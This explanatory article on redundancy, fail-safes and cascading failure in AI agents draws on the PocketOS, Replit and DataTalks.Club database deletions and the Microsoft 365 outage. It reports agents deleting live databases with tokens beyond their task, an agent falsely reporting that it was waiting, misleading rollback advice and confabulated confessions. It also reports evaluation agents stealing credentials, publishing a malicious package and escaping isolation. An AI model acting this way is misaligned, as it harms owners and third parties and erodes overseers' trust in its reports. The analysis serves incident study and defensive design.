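# Redundancy, fail-safes and cascading failure in deployed AI agents

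## What are redundancy, fail-safes and cascading failure when the worker is an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to read, an agent runs commands, edits files, changes databases and sends requests to other companies' services. It often takes many steps before a person looks at the result, so a mistake can do damage before anyone sees it.

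Engineers of railways, aircraft and computer networks faced comparable problems long before language models existed. They used redundancy, which means having more than one way to do or check something, so that one can fail without loss. They also used fail-safes, designs in which a fault leads to a harmless state, usually a stop. Some of their systems still suffered cascading failures, in which one part's breakdown causes others to break down, and engineers found that protective mechanisms sometimes contribute to these failures.

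### One task and its parts

Suppose a small online shop's checkout page adds the wrong delivery charge. The shop keeps a test copy of its website, filled with invented customers and orders, where developers can break things without doing harm. A developer asks an agent to find and fix the fault on the test copy.

A language model alone can only produce text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, gives the model the request and the relevant files, runs whatever action the model's output calls for, feeds back the result and applies limits, such as a maximum number of steps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) treat an agent as a model plus a harness, and a fault can occur in either.

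A tool is an operation that the model can request through the harness, such as reading a file, querying the test database or asking the hosting company to restart a server. Outside services require proof that the caller is authorized, so the harness sends a credential. This is usually a token, a secret string that the service checks before carrying out the request. (Language models also process text in units called tokens, which are unrelated.) Each credential has a scope, the systems and operations that it permits.

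Wang and colleagues write a task as four items, *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*). *G* is a test that the final state must pass, such as whether the page charges the right amount. *I* is the list of conditions that must hold throughout, such as that no real order changes. *A* is the set of actions the agent may take, and *B* is its budget of time, money or steps.

*A* is what the developer meant to allow, while the credential's scope is what the service will accept, and a good deal of trouble comes from the gap between them. If the shop's token opens the live website as well as the test copy, then deleting the live database is outside *A* but inside the scope, and the hosting company's software will carry out the request. Issuing such a token is an operational lapse, which is a mistake or omission in how people set up, connect or watch an agent rather than a flaw in the model. The agent could finish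 a hundred repairs without anyone noticing the lapse.

### Faults, errors, failures and what to do about them

Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a cause, an error is the wrong state it produces, and a failure is the visible breach of what the system was meant to do. Suppose a settings file on the test copy of a shop's system contains the address of the live database. This is the fault, and it may remain there for months. The error occurs when the agent reads the file and lists the live database as the test one in its working notes. The failure occurs when the agent deletes the "test" orders and real customers lose theirs.

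An error does not always lead to failure. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can recover from a malformed command, whereas an unauthorised disclosure is a safety failure whatever the final answer. The chain from fault to failure can also repeat, because one component's failure is a fault for the next component that relies on it. For example, the warehouse system reads the emptied order table and ships nothing. A cascade occurs when this repetition continues through a system.

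Redundancy can interrupt the chain at several points. A second reviewer may spot the wrong address, and a nightly backup may restore the orders. The value of redundancy depends on how separate the spare is. A backup that the same token can delete may be lost along with the original. That would be a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate protections fail for the same reason.

Fail-safe design determines what a system does after something has gone wrong. In a train's air brakes, pressure holds the brakes off, so a leak applies them and the train stops. An airliner can't stop in flight, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault, perhaps in a reduced form. An agent's harness can follow either pattern. If it cannot confirm which database it has reached, it can halt the task, or it can let the agent keep reading and diagnosing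 while blocking every change. The harness may also contain a circuit breaker, software that automatically cuts off calls once errors or actions pass a set limit, such as twenty deletions in a minute.

Wang and colleagues measure safety and completion separately because stopping can leave a task unfinished. Task completion means that *G* holds at the end. Policy-compliant completion also requires that every action belonged to *A* and that the conditions in *I* held. Safe termination allows the agent to abstain or hand the task to a person without finishing it. An agent that halts at the first doubt can therefore do well on safe termination while completing nothing.

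If an agent halts while working on a test website, the developer loses an afternoon. If the same agent halts halfway through moving live orders from an old table to a new one, the shop may be unable to take payments. Stopping is therefore not automatically harmless, so somebody has to work out the harmless state for each task, and past a certain step there may not be one.

### A cascade in detail: Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026

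The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026 cut off email for organisations around the world for almost a day. AI did not cause the outage, which Microsoft described as "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI" (quoted in IBTimes Australia, *Microsoft Outage Explained*, 2026). It is still a useful case for understanding agents because a redundancy mechanism spread the failure, and Microsoft explained that mechanism in enough detail to follow.

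The outage began in a networking gateway, the layer of servers that requests pass through on their way to services such as email. Microsoft runs two gateway systems of different design so that many services can switch to the other if one breaks. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, explained the causes in a post on 16 November, which ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) quotes at length.

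The oldest cause dated from July, when Microsoft began installing a fix that contained a defect. Under certain loads the defect caused lock contention, which iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains as many tasks queuing for one shared resource and stalling while they wait. Affected servers stopped responding. Microsoft had rolled out the change gradually over several weeks and saw no problem for more than three months. Its load tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the contention was worse on newer machines with more cores.

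According to Microsoft's final report of 20 November, summarised in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, a routing problem in the eastern United States made requests to Teams, the chat and meeting service, time out at 01:07 UTC on the day of the outage. Teams traffic moved automatically to the gateway that also carried Exchange Online, the email service. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service at the time. Lamanna had attributed this to an unrelated issue from the previous day, but the final report attributes it to the routine deployment of a new version. Either way, the remaining servers had spare capacity, and nothing further went wrong for about 15 hours.

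At 16:20 UTC, with North American demand at its peak, gateway servers began to freeze. Traffic-management software redirected their requests to healthy servers, as it does whenever a machine fails. Lamanna called this "normally what makes the service resilient". But the added load made the healthy servers more likely to hit the same defect, and as they froze too, the software redirected their traffic in turn. Once North American capacity had run out, it sent requests to other regions, which spread the overload. In less than two hours the defect had affected servers across the fleet. At worst, more than 80% of servers were unresponsive, a figure that the final report applies to North America. Internal partitions, or bulkheads, should have confined the damage but failed to because of a separate issue that Lamanna did not explain.

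An example with invented numbers shows why the causes were harmless separately but ruinous in combination. Suppose 100 servers share 8,000 requests a second, and each one freezes above 100 requests a second. Normally each handles 80. With 14 servers out of service, the rest handle 93 each. With all 100 running but 10% more traffic, each handles 88. With both changes, each remaining server faces 102. When one freezes, the other 85 face about 103.5 each, and by the time half of the original 86 have frozen, the rest face more than 200 each, with nothing in the process to reduce the load.

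Had each server simply refused whatever exceeded its limit, the 86 would have handled 8,600 of the 8,800 requests, and about one request in 44 would have met an error message. Engineers call this load shedding. (The real defect had no sharp limit; a higher load raised the chance of a freeze. The feedback is the same.)

The same loop recurred during recovery, when restored servers received all the waiting traffic at once and froze again. Microsoft's automatic recovery could not handle a failure this broad, and its rollback tools could not quickly undo a change that was months old. Engineers had to take servers out of service in groups, and El Cronista (2026) lists five steps for each machine, including two restarts. Active impact lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

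Redundancy also helped. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered earlier because they could move to the other gateway. Exchange Online had no such option and was disrupted longest. A queue also protected email by holding undelivered messages, and Microsoft doubled the period for retrying them to 48 hours. It found no permanently lost business messages, although some messages to long-inactive consumer mailboxes expired.

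Safe Links is a security check that inspects web addresses before a user opens them. IT之家's *微软公布 Outlook 全球宕机最终报告* (2026), citing the final report, states that some users saw an option to skip this inspection during the outage, depending on their organisation's policy. The option let people keep working without a safeguard, which is a less comfortable fail-operational trade-off than the email queue's slower delivery to keep messages safe.

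IT之家 also lists Microsoft's planned repairs, including keeping Teams failovers inside the affected region and dividing gateway capacity into separate pools for different workloads. Both give up some flexibility. A large shared pool absorbs small failures better than several small pools do, but it also lets a large failure spread further.

### Why harmless parts combine: Perrow and Reason

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which opens with the near-disaster at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He sorted systems by two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that there is little slack between parts, so disturbances spread at once, steps cannot wait, and the only substitutes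 are mostly those the designers built in. Perrow classed a university as complex but loosely coupled, a dam as tightly coupled but simple, and a nuclear plant as both complex and tightly coupled. He argued that serious accidents are "normal" in systems with both properties, in the sense that they follow from the structure however careful the staff are. He also argued that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding more interactions.

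The gateway fits this description well. A routing problem, a deployment and a defect from July interacted only because they involved the same machines. According to El Cronista's timeline, engineers needed until 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, to establish that they were short of servers and not facing a surge in traffic. A weakness of Perrow's theory is that he placed industries on his chart by judgement and had no measure of either property, so designers can use it to see where to worry but not to estimate an accident rate.

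In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason divided the human errors that contribute to accidents into active and latent ones. Active errors have effects almost at once, and pilots or control-room crews typically make them. Designers, managers and maintenance crews make latent errors, often long before an accident, and these do no harm until they combine with other events and breach the system's defences. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), he used the term "latent conditions" instead, which is better because a sensible decision can create one.

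The July defect was a latent condition, and so was the test laboratories' preference for weaker machines. Microsoft's published explanation identifies no active error; ordinary demand and automatic failover were the trigger. In the online shop, the agent has the role that Reason gave the pilot. Its deletion of the wrong database would be the active error, and the over-broad token the latent condition. A developer can find and replace the token before anything goes wrong, but nobody can list in advance every wrong action a model might choose.

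### Where agents differ from ordinary automation

Much of this carries over to agents unchanged. Wang and colleagues argue that the classical problems of retries, stored state and outside effects take a new form. They support this with engineering reasoning and individual examples. None of the 95 failed runs in their sample changed a shared or third-party system, so their data can't be used to estimate how often the outside effects they describe occur.

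Networks lose messages, so an ordinary program that gets no answer sends its request again, which is called a retry. Programmers make retries safe with idempotent operations, which have the same effect whether the program sends them once or many times. "Set the delivery charge to £4" is idempotent. Repeating "Refund £40 to this card" could refund the customer twice, so a payment program attaches a unique key to the request, and the payment service ignores a second request with the same key.

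All of this assumes that the second request is a copy of the first. But an agent's model writes the second request from scratch, so the wording, the amount or the number of requests may change. For example, one refund of £40 may return as two of £20. A key that the software derived from the original request may then fail to match, and the customer would get the money twice. The harness could issue the key itself before the model writes anything, but it would still have to recognise that two different requests are for the same refund.

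An integrity check can confirm that a stored record has not changed since the system wrote it, but not that the record is true. This matters for agents because much of their stored state consists of statements about the world. Wang and colleagues trace one case through a log from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm in which researchers test agents. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, and the agent had not copied anything.

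No integrity check would have flagged the entry saying that Alex had been asked. Monitoring software can detect a frozen gateway server because it stops responding, but this agent kept producing well-formed progress reports. Two of the agent's own observations had contained evidence against its assumption.

Only two of the agent's 98 actions in that run changed anything outside it: the new account name and the misdirected message. Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state would reverse neither. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that engineers already know this problem from transactions that span several systems. Agents make it worse because their frameworks often keep no record of which outside effects have already occurred, so a restored agent can repeat a payment.

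The outside service largely determines whether anyone can then repair the damage. It may use soft delete, which keeps deleted data recoverable for a set period before destroying them. Otherwise, the owner may need a compensating action, which offsets an action that cannot be undone, as a refund offsets a mistaken charge.

An agent that makes no mistake can also be stopped when an outside service it depends on fails. IBTimes UK reports that during the Microsoft outage, OpenAI recorded more errors than usual on its Microsoft 365 connector, and many requests through Anthropic's mail, calendar and search tools failed until Microsoft repaired its gateway.

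## How does a missing safeguard turn a routine task into a large loss?

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the events on X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which ABC News' *AI agent error causes mayhem at tech company* (2026) dates to the next day. Mahmoud Abdelwahab then gave the account of Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence of events.

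### The PocketOS deletion, step by step

The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy like the one in the online shop example, when it ran into a credential mismatch. An engineer would probably have asked a colleague which credential to use. The agent instead set out to delete a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files.

The agent needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. But the token worked across PocketOS's entire Railway account, including the live system.

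The agent then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. The request contained the token, the operation "volumeDelete" and the identifier of a volume that turned out to hold the live data. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. If a person had deleted the same volume through Railway's web dashboard, they would have had 48 hours to undo it.

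Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and the backups were lost too. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old.

| Step | What would have ended the chain |
|---|---|
| The agent meets a credential mismatch and turns to deletion | A harness that halts at credential errors, or asks a person before any deletion |
| It finds a token in an unrelated file | Keeping tokens out of files that the agent can read |
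| The token opens the whole account | A token that permits only domain changes, or that cannot reach live data |
| One call deletes the volume at once | Confirmation through a channel the agent cannot use, or soft delete |
| The volume's backups go with it | A separate copy that the token cannot delete and the owner knows how to restore |

Halting at the error, hiding the token or limiting its permissions would each have prevented the deletion, and either soft delete or a separate backup would have made it easy to reverse. Responsibility was split among three companies. PocketOS stored the token, Cursor supplied the harness, and Railway designed the tokens, the deletion call and the backups.

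Crane says Cursor advertises "Destructive Guardrails" against exactly this kind of command. He doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to run commands without asking him, an important detail. According to a reply in a Cursor forum thread titled *CRITICAL*, about a different user's lost file, the agent can delete files without asking if the user has set it to run everything automatically and has switched off deletion protection.

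PocketOS had two safeguards: Cursor's standing instructions to the model and the company's own project rules. Crane writes that both failed at the same time. Both were text that the same model read, and neither could block a command, so whatever led the model to disregard one would probably have led it to disregard the other. This was a common-cause failure, and PocketOS had something closer to one weak safeguard than to two.

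Aaron Rose of the security firm Check Point, quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, concludes that every agent needs its own account with only the permissions its work requires. That is sensible, but it wouldn't have been enough here, because the agent used a token meant for another purpose that a person had left accessible. It could have done the same from its own account.

The loss grew as it reached PocketOS's customers, the car rental firms. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the payment histories held by Stripe, a card processor. The restored database was an old copy that lacked customers who had signed up in the previous three months, but those customers still existed in Stripe, which kept billing them.

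### Were there narrower tokens, and did the backups survive?

Crane writes that Railway has no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed. A customer could create a token for the whole account, one workspace, or one project and even a single environment within it. OAuth also lets a user grant specific permissions to an outside application. He concedes that Railway's token-creation page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the job required.

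Railway is right that Crane could have had a narrower token, but a more specific version of Crane's complaint still holds. Workspace and project tokens limit where a caller may act but, according to Abdelwahab's description, not what the caller may do there. He mentions finer permissions only for OAuth. If the domains Crane managed belonged to the live service, a token restricted to the live environment could still have deleted the live volume, while a token restricted to staging would have protected the database but could not have managed those domains.

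The disagreement over backups had a clearer outcome. Crane believed that the deletion had destroyed every recent copy. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, even for customers who have not set up backups. The agent's call had also marked the customer's backups as deleted, which made them look unavailable on Railway's website. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

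The offsite copy saved PocketOS's data but did not shorten the outage, because nobody can start restoring a backup they don't know about. An outage like this lasts as long as it takes to notice the loss, find a usable copy, restore it and reconcile it with whatever has happened since. Crane noticed quickly and had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Finding a copy took most of the weekend, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. In the meantime, he restored the old backup because he had no recent one.

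Railway has since extended the dashboard's 48-hour deletion delay to the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself. Unlike that step, the delay lets existing automated scripts keep working, because a script that deletes a volume still gets an immediate response.

Publicity about the offsite copies then led at least one customer to expect too much of them. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad had lost a business's records to a command run inside the database and asked for the recovery that PocketOS had received. The answer was no, because Railway's snapshots protected against the deletion of a volume, and here the volume was intact but the database on it had been emptied. In another thread, *Database Recovery*, Railway told persone950 in an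 automated reply that it does not recover data lost to "user-initiated actions". On a plain reading, that phrase would cover the PocketOS deletion too, so other customers can't count on the same recovery.

### The same call had destroyed data eleven days earlier

On 13 April, a Railway customer reported losing a live database through the same volumeDelete call (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). Two volumes were attached at the same location, which stopped the database program from starting. The customer tried to fix this by deleting one volume, but deleted the wrong one.

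The customer writes "I deleted the wrong one" and mentions no agent. An agent may have been involved, but nothing in the thread suggests so, and the loss appears to be an ordinary human mix-up. It closely resembles the PocketOS loss. In both cases, whoever deleted the volume was trying to clear an error and had misjudged which data the volume held. The lack of an undo was enough to turn either mistake into a large loss.

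A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. At least one employee therefore knew about the gap before the PocketOS deletion. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's description of offsite backups kept for every customer. It is unclear from the thread whether no such copy of this volume existed, the employee did not know of it, or the employee did not think it was available for a customer's own mistake.

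### Why the agent's "confession" is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done this. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had checked nothing and had violated every principle in its instructions. Crane presents this reply as "the agent on the record, in writing". Many news reports repeated it, though The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised skepticism about details that the chatbot itself had supplied.

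By the time Crane asked, the conversation presumably contained the rules, the command and the news that the database was gone. A model can write a fluent admission from those alone, whatever produced the command. The model might have written much the same text if it had lost track of the rules among thousands of other words, mistaken one volume for another, or weighed the risk and gone ahead, so we can't determine from the admission which of these happened.

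The agent also confessed to more than the record supports. The one system rule quoted in its confession forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands", but the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, not through git, a program that tracks versions of code. The deletion arguably broke the spirit of the rule, as the agent argued in its confession, but it didn't break the rule as literally worded.

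Experiments give further reason to doubt models' accounts of their own reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one in which researchers arranged the examples in a multiple-choice prompt so that the right answer always came first, and the models followed the pattern. In another, researchers planted hints to the answer, and models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977, people likewise confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably had not caused them. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) also draws a comparison with confabulation, in which patients with certain brain injuries sincerely give false explanations of their own behaviour.

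Training may make this worse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a research review, reports that rewarding a model for helpful responses can also reward convincing confabulation, and that a model's self-reports can change considerably with the wording of the question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) identifies sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, as another source of coherent but misleading reasons. A founder who has just lost his database is likely to word his questions in a way that encourages the agent to apologize.

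However, some evidence suggests that models' self-reports can be accurate. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to make decisions according to particular preferences and then asked them, in a separate conversation, what those preferences were. The models learned to describe their preferences accurately without being trained to do so, though much later than they learned to act on them. At one stage a model scored 0.92 on the decisions and 0.83 on the faithfulness of its self-reports. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) likewise argues that models' explanations help to predict their behaviour.

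So self-reports can carry information. But the researchers who trained the preferences into the model knew the right answer and could score many reports against it, while Crane had only one report and no independent record of the cause. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the general point that a plausible rationale is evidence that a model can write rationales, not that it has identified the source of a decision.

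Parts of the confession are still useful because they can be checked. A log of the agent's commands would show whether it ever opened Railway's documentation, and the conversation would show whether anyone had asked it to delete anything. An investigator with those records would hardly need the confession. Recreating the situation many times with one element changed, such as the wording of the rule, would reveal more about the cause.

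### The same links in other losses

An agent's statements after an accident can also do harm, as they nearly did in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when, Fortune reported, it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, Lemkin ran one anyway and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently.

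Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" before the deletion. At most software companies, a freeze blocks the systems that publish changes. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to the model, which could still write to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that this should never have been possible. He announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The database separation and planning mode use software to enforce the kind of restriction that Lemkin had given only as an instruction.

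This agent apologised too, and wrote that it had panicked. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, notes that Lemkin had scolded it at length and asked it to write a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support staff. The agent's talk of panic is therefore weak evidence of the cause.

The agent at DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses, did not disobey any instructions. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in March 2026 under the name alexeyondata. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing everything it manages. On 26 February he asked the agent Claude Code to set up a new website from a new computer, but he had left the state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and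 began building duplicates.

Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across. He did not notice the agent unpack it and replace the current one with it. The agent then proposed "terraform destroy", which deletes everything listed in the state file, and said this would be cleaner than removing items one by one. That sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it run. But the state file now described the live course platform, so the command deleted the platform's servers, network and database, including two and a half years of students' work.

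A small setup mistake on a new laptop, which Fortune (2026) gives as the root cause, led to the duplicates. The live platform was deleted only after Grigorev had corrected that mistake. By his account, the destroy command would have removed only the duplicates if the correct file had still been missing.

Claude had also advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. In a later interview with Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he took responsibility and said access boundaries matter more than trying to block every dangerous command. His own case supports this, because "terraform destroy" is a suitable command for removing duplicates, and a separate setup would have kept it away from the course data.

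Deleting the database also deleted its automatic backups, as happened at PocketOS. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud company that hosted the database, found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own account. He knew of this copy within about an hour and a half of the deletion, but AWS did not finish restoring it until the following evening. Knowing that a copy exists is therefore not quite enough either. Grigorev now uses software that restores a backup every night and runs a query on the restored database, so he has a recent copy and proof that it works.

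AWS has also had a disputed case. Reuters reported on 20 February 2026 that AWS had confirmed a December outage of a cost-management feature, which the Financial Times had already covered. According to GeekWire's summary, the Financial Times story relied on four people familiar with the matter, who described a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

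Amazon said publicly that the cause was user error, "not AI". It said a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) had affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. The Stack quotes Amazon as saying that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

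These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In Reason's terms, the role's broad permissions were a latent condition and the deletion was an active error, and the outage would not have happened without both. Amazon is right that a person or a simple script with the same role could have done the same damage, but that doesn't mean they would have done so as often. An engineer asked to fix a small problem in a live service would rarely start by deleting the service. Whether agents do this more often is an empirical question that Amazon's statement doesn't answer. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, would guard against such mistakes by engineers or agents.

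The most recent case may not have involved an agent. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 first said it knew nothing of an AI explanation. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted independently. Later that day TV4 announced that its investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff referred questions to TV4.

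"The human factor" could mean that a person deleted the files or gave an agent permission to delete them. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reads Lindqvist as not ruling out AI entirely, while Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* quotes her as saying that the AI account is not true. Nobody disputes that the backup failed, which Lindqvist called the big problem in remarks carried by KultureGeek's *The Challenge : une saison entière disparaît des serveurs* (2026). The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can edit the series again, which Aftonbladet's source estimated would take several hundred days of work. The incident is best counted as a backup failure with an unproven trigger.

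### Which links recur, and who vouches for them

The most common factor in these incidents is access broader than the task required. It appears at PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club, and in Amazon's own explanation of its outage. Immediate deletion and confusion about backups also recur. Crane, Lemkin and Grigorev each had reason at first to think their data were gone, but all three got them back. Mastiff seems to have had the opposite problem, a backup that did not work when it was needed. Testing a restore beforehand would probably have exposed either problem.

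Disobedience is less common in these cases than readers of the headlines would think. The agents at PocketOS and Replit acted against instructions, but Grigorev's agent announced its plan and he let it proceed. These cases became public because somebody wrote about them or talked to a newspaper, so they can show how a loss unfolds but can't be used to estimate how often such losses happen.

Early reports tend to overstate the final loss. The OECD's incident monitor publishes machine-written entries. Its *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* describes the data as permanently lost, but Lemkin recovered it. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, also from the OECD, likewise lists all the backups as deleted. Both parties have confirmed some facts, but others rest on one side's account.

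| Case | Both sides confirm | One side's word |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The deletion call, the account-wide token, the recovery | Crane: the credential mismatch, the unrelated file, the token's purpose. Railway: offsite backups for every customer |
| Replit | The agent's deletion of live data | Lemkin: the wording of the freeze, the false advice about rollback |
| DataTalks.Club | Nothing, as only one side has spoken | Grigorev: the whole sequence, including AWS's hidden snapshot |
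| Amazon | A December interruption in which engineers used AI tools | The newspaper's sources: 13 hours, "delete and recreate". Amazon: the misconfigured role, no customer enquiries |
| *The Challenge Sverige* | The loss of the finished edit | Aftonbladet's sources: the agent. TV4: human error, the failed backup |

Cursor and Anthropic could add the most to the account of what happened at PocketOS, since their systems ran the agent and the model. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it reported the recovery.

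## What failed when AI companies' own agents reached outside systems?

PocketOS and the other companies in the previous section mostly damaged their own data. In 2026, agents run by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta entered systems that belonged to other organisations. Most of these agents were in tests or training rather than in use by customers. The cases are still relevant to deployment because the agents had live network access and reached real systems, whose owners had never agreed to take part in a test.

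Several of the tests told the agent to attack something. Before releasing a model, developers want to know how well it can break into computers. One common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must find a secret hidden on another machine. The developers intended that machine to be fictional, so what happened to real organisations was an accident.

### Anthropic's open connection

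Anthropic described three such accidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. They happened during exercises it ran with Irregular, a contractor that builds security tests for AI developers. Claude's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online. Neither company knew this, and Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between them.

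The mistake removed two protections at once, network isolation and the model's own caution. An agent that recognises the open internet can stop, but the prompt had given the model a reason to treat every real system as part of the exercise. Both protections therefore rested on the same false assumption, which made this a common-cause failure much like the one at PocketOS. Anthropic had also left out the filters and monitoring that accompany its released models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. It believes those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

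The worst harm came from Claude Opus 4.7, whose fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain. In four runs, the model took credentials from the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Hindustan Times reports that the model also deleted records, which Anthropic's July post does not mention. Another model, an internal research prototype, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

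Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a scanner at a security firm, which was exposed only because it installs new packages to check them for malware. The package stole the firm's credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get further into the firm's systems. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, before Anthropic knew that anything had happened.

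The earliest of these incidents dates from April. Anthropic found them in July, after OpenAI's disclosure of a similar accident prompted it to search its own records. It began the search, which covered 141,006 runs, on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day as a first fix, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in the logs for up to about three months.

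Hindustan Times reports that by September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 accessed an outside system and read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed. An agent that recognises a problem can stop safely only if its harness provides a way to do so.

### One contractor, three developers

Irregular also ran the tests behind the Google and Meta cases. Tribune Online lists both cases but does not name the contractor. In May, a misconfigured test environment let a Gemini model reach the internet, where it entered three companies' systems by guessing passwords and using exposed credentials. In July, a misconfigured environment reportedly let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 break into a third-party service. Tribune Online gives no dates for detection or repair in either case, so the two cases show little about response times.

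Together with Anthropic's three original incidents, that makes seven outside organisations if none appears twice. Anthropic uses outside testers partly to get an independent assessment, but developers that hire the same tester are exposed to the same mistakes. Each developer may have a capable security team, yet all of those teams can be relying on one contractor's belief that a network is closed.

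Anthropic writes that either it or the contractor could have checked the network before the tests began or watched the logs while they ran, so the contractor isn't solely to blame. Anthropic's post covers only its own runs and doesn't show whether the same setting was wrong at Google and Meta. Either way, developers can check a supposedly sealed environment by trying to reach the internet from inside it before putting an agent there, instead of relying on someone's description of it.

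### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had no open connection to outside systems, but they exploited previously unknown flaws in the software OpenAI was using to isolate them. Then, between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces this to a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must find and exploit a software flaw.

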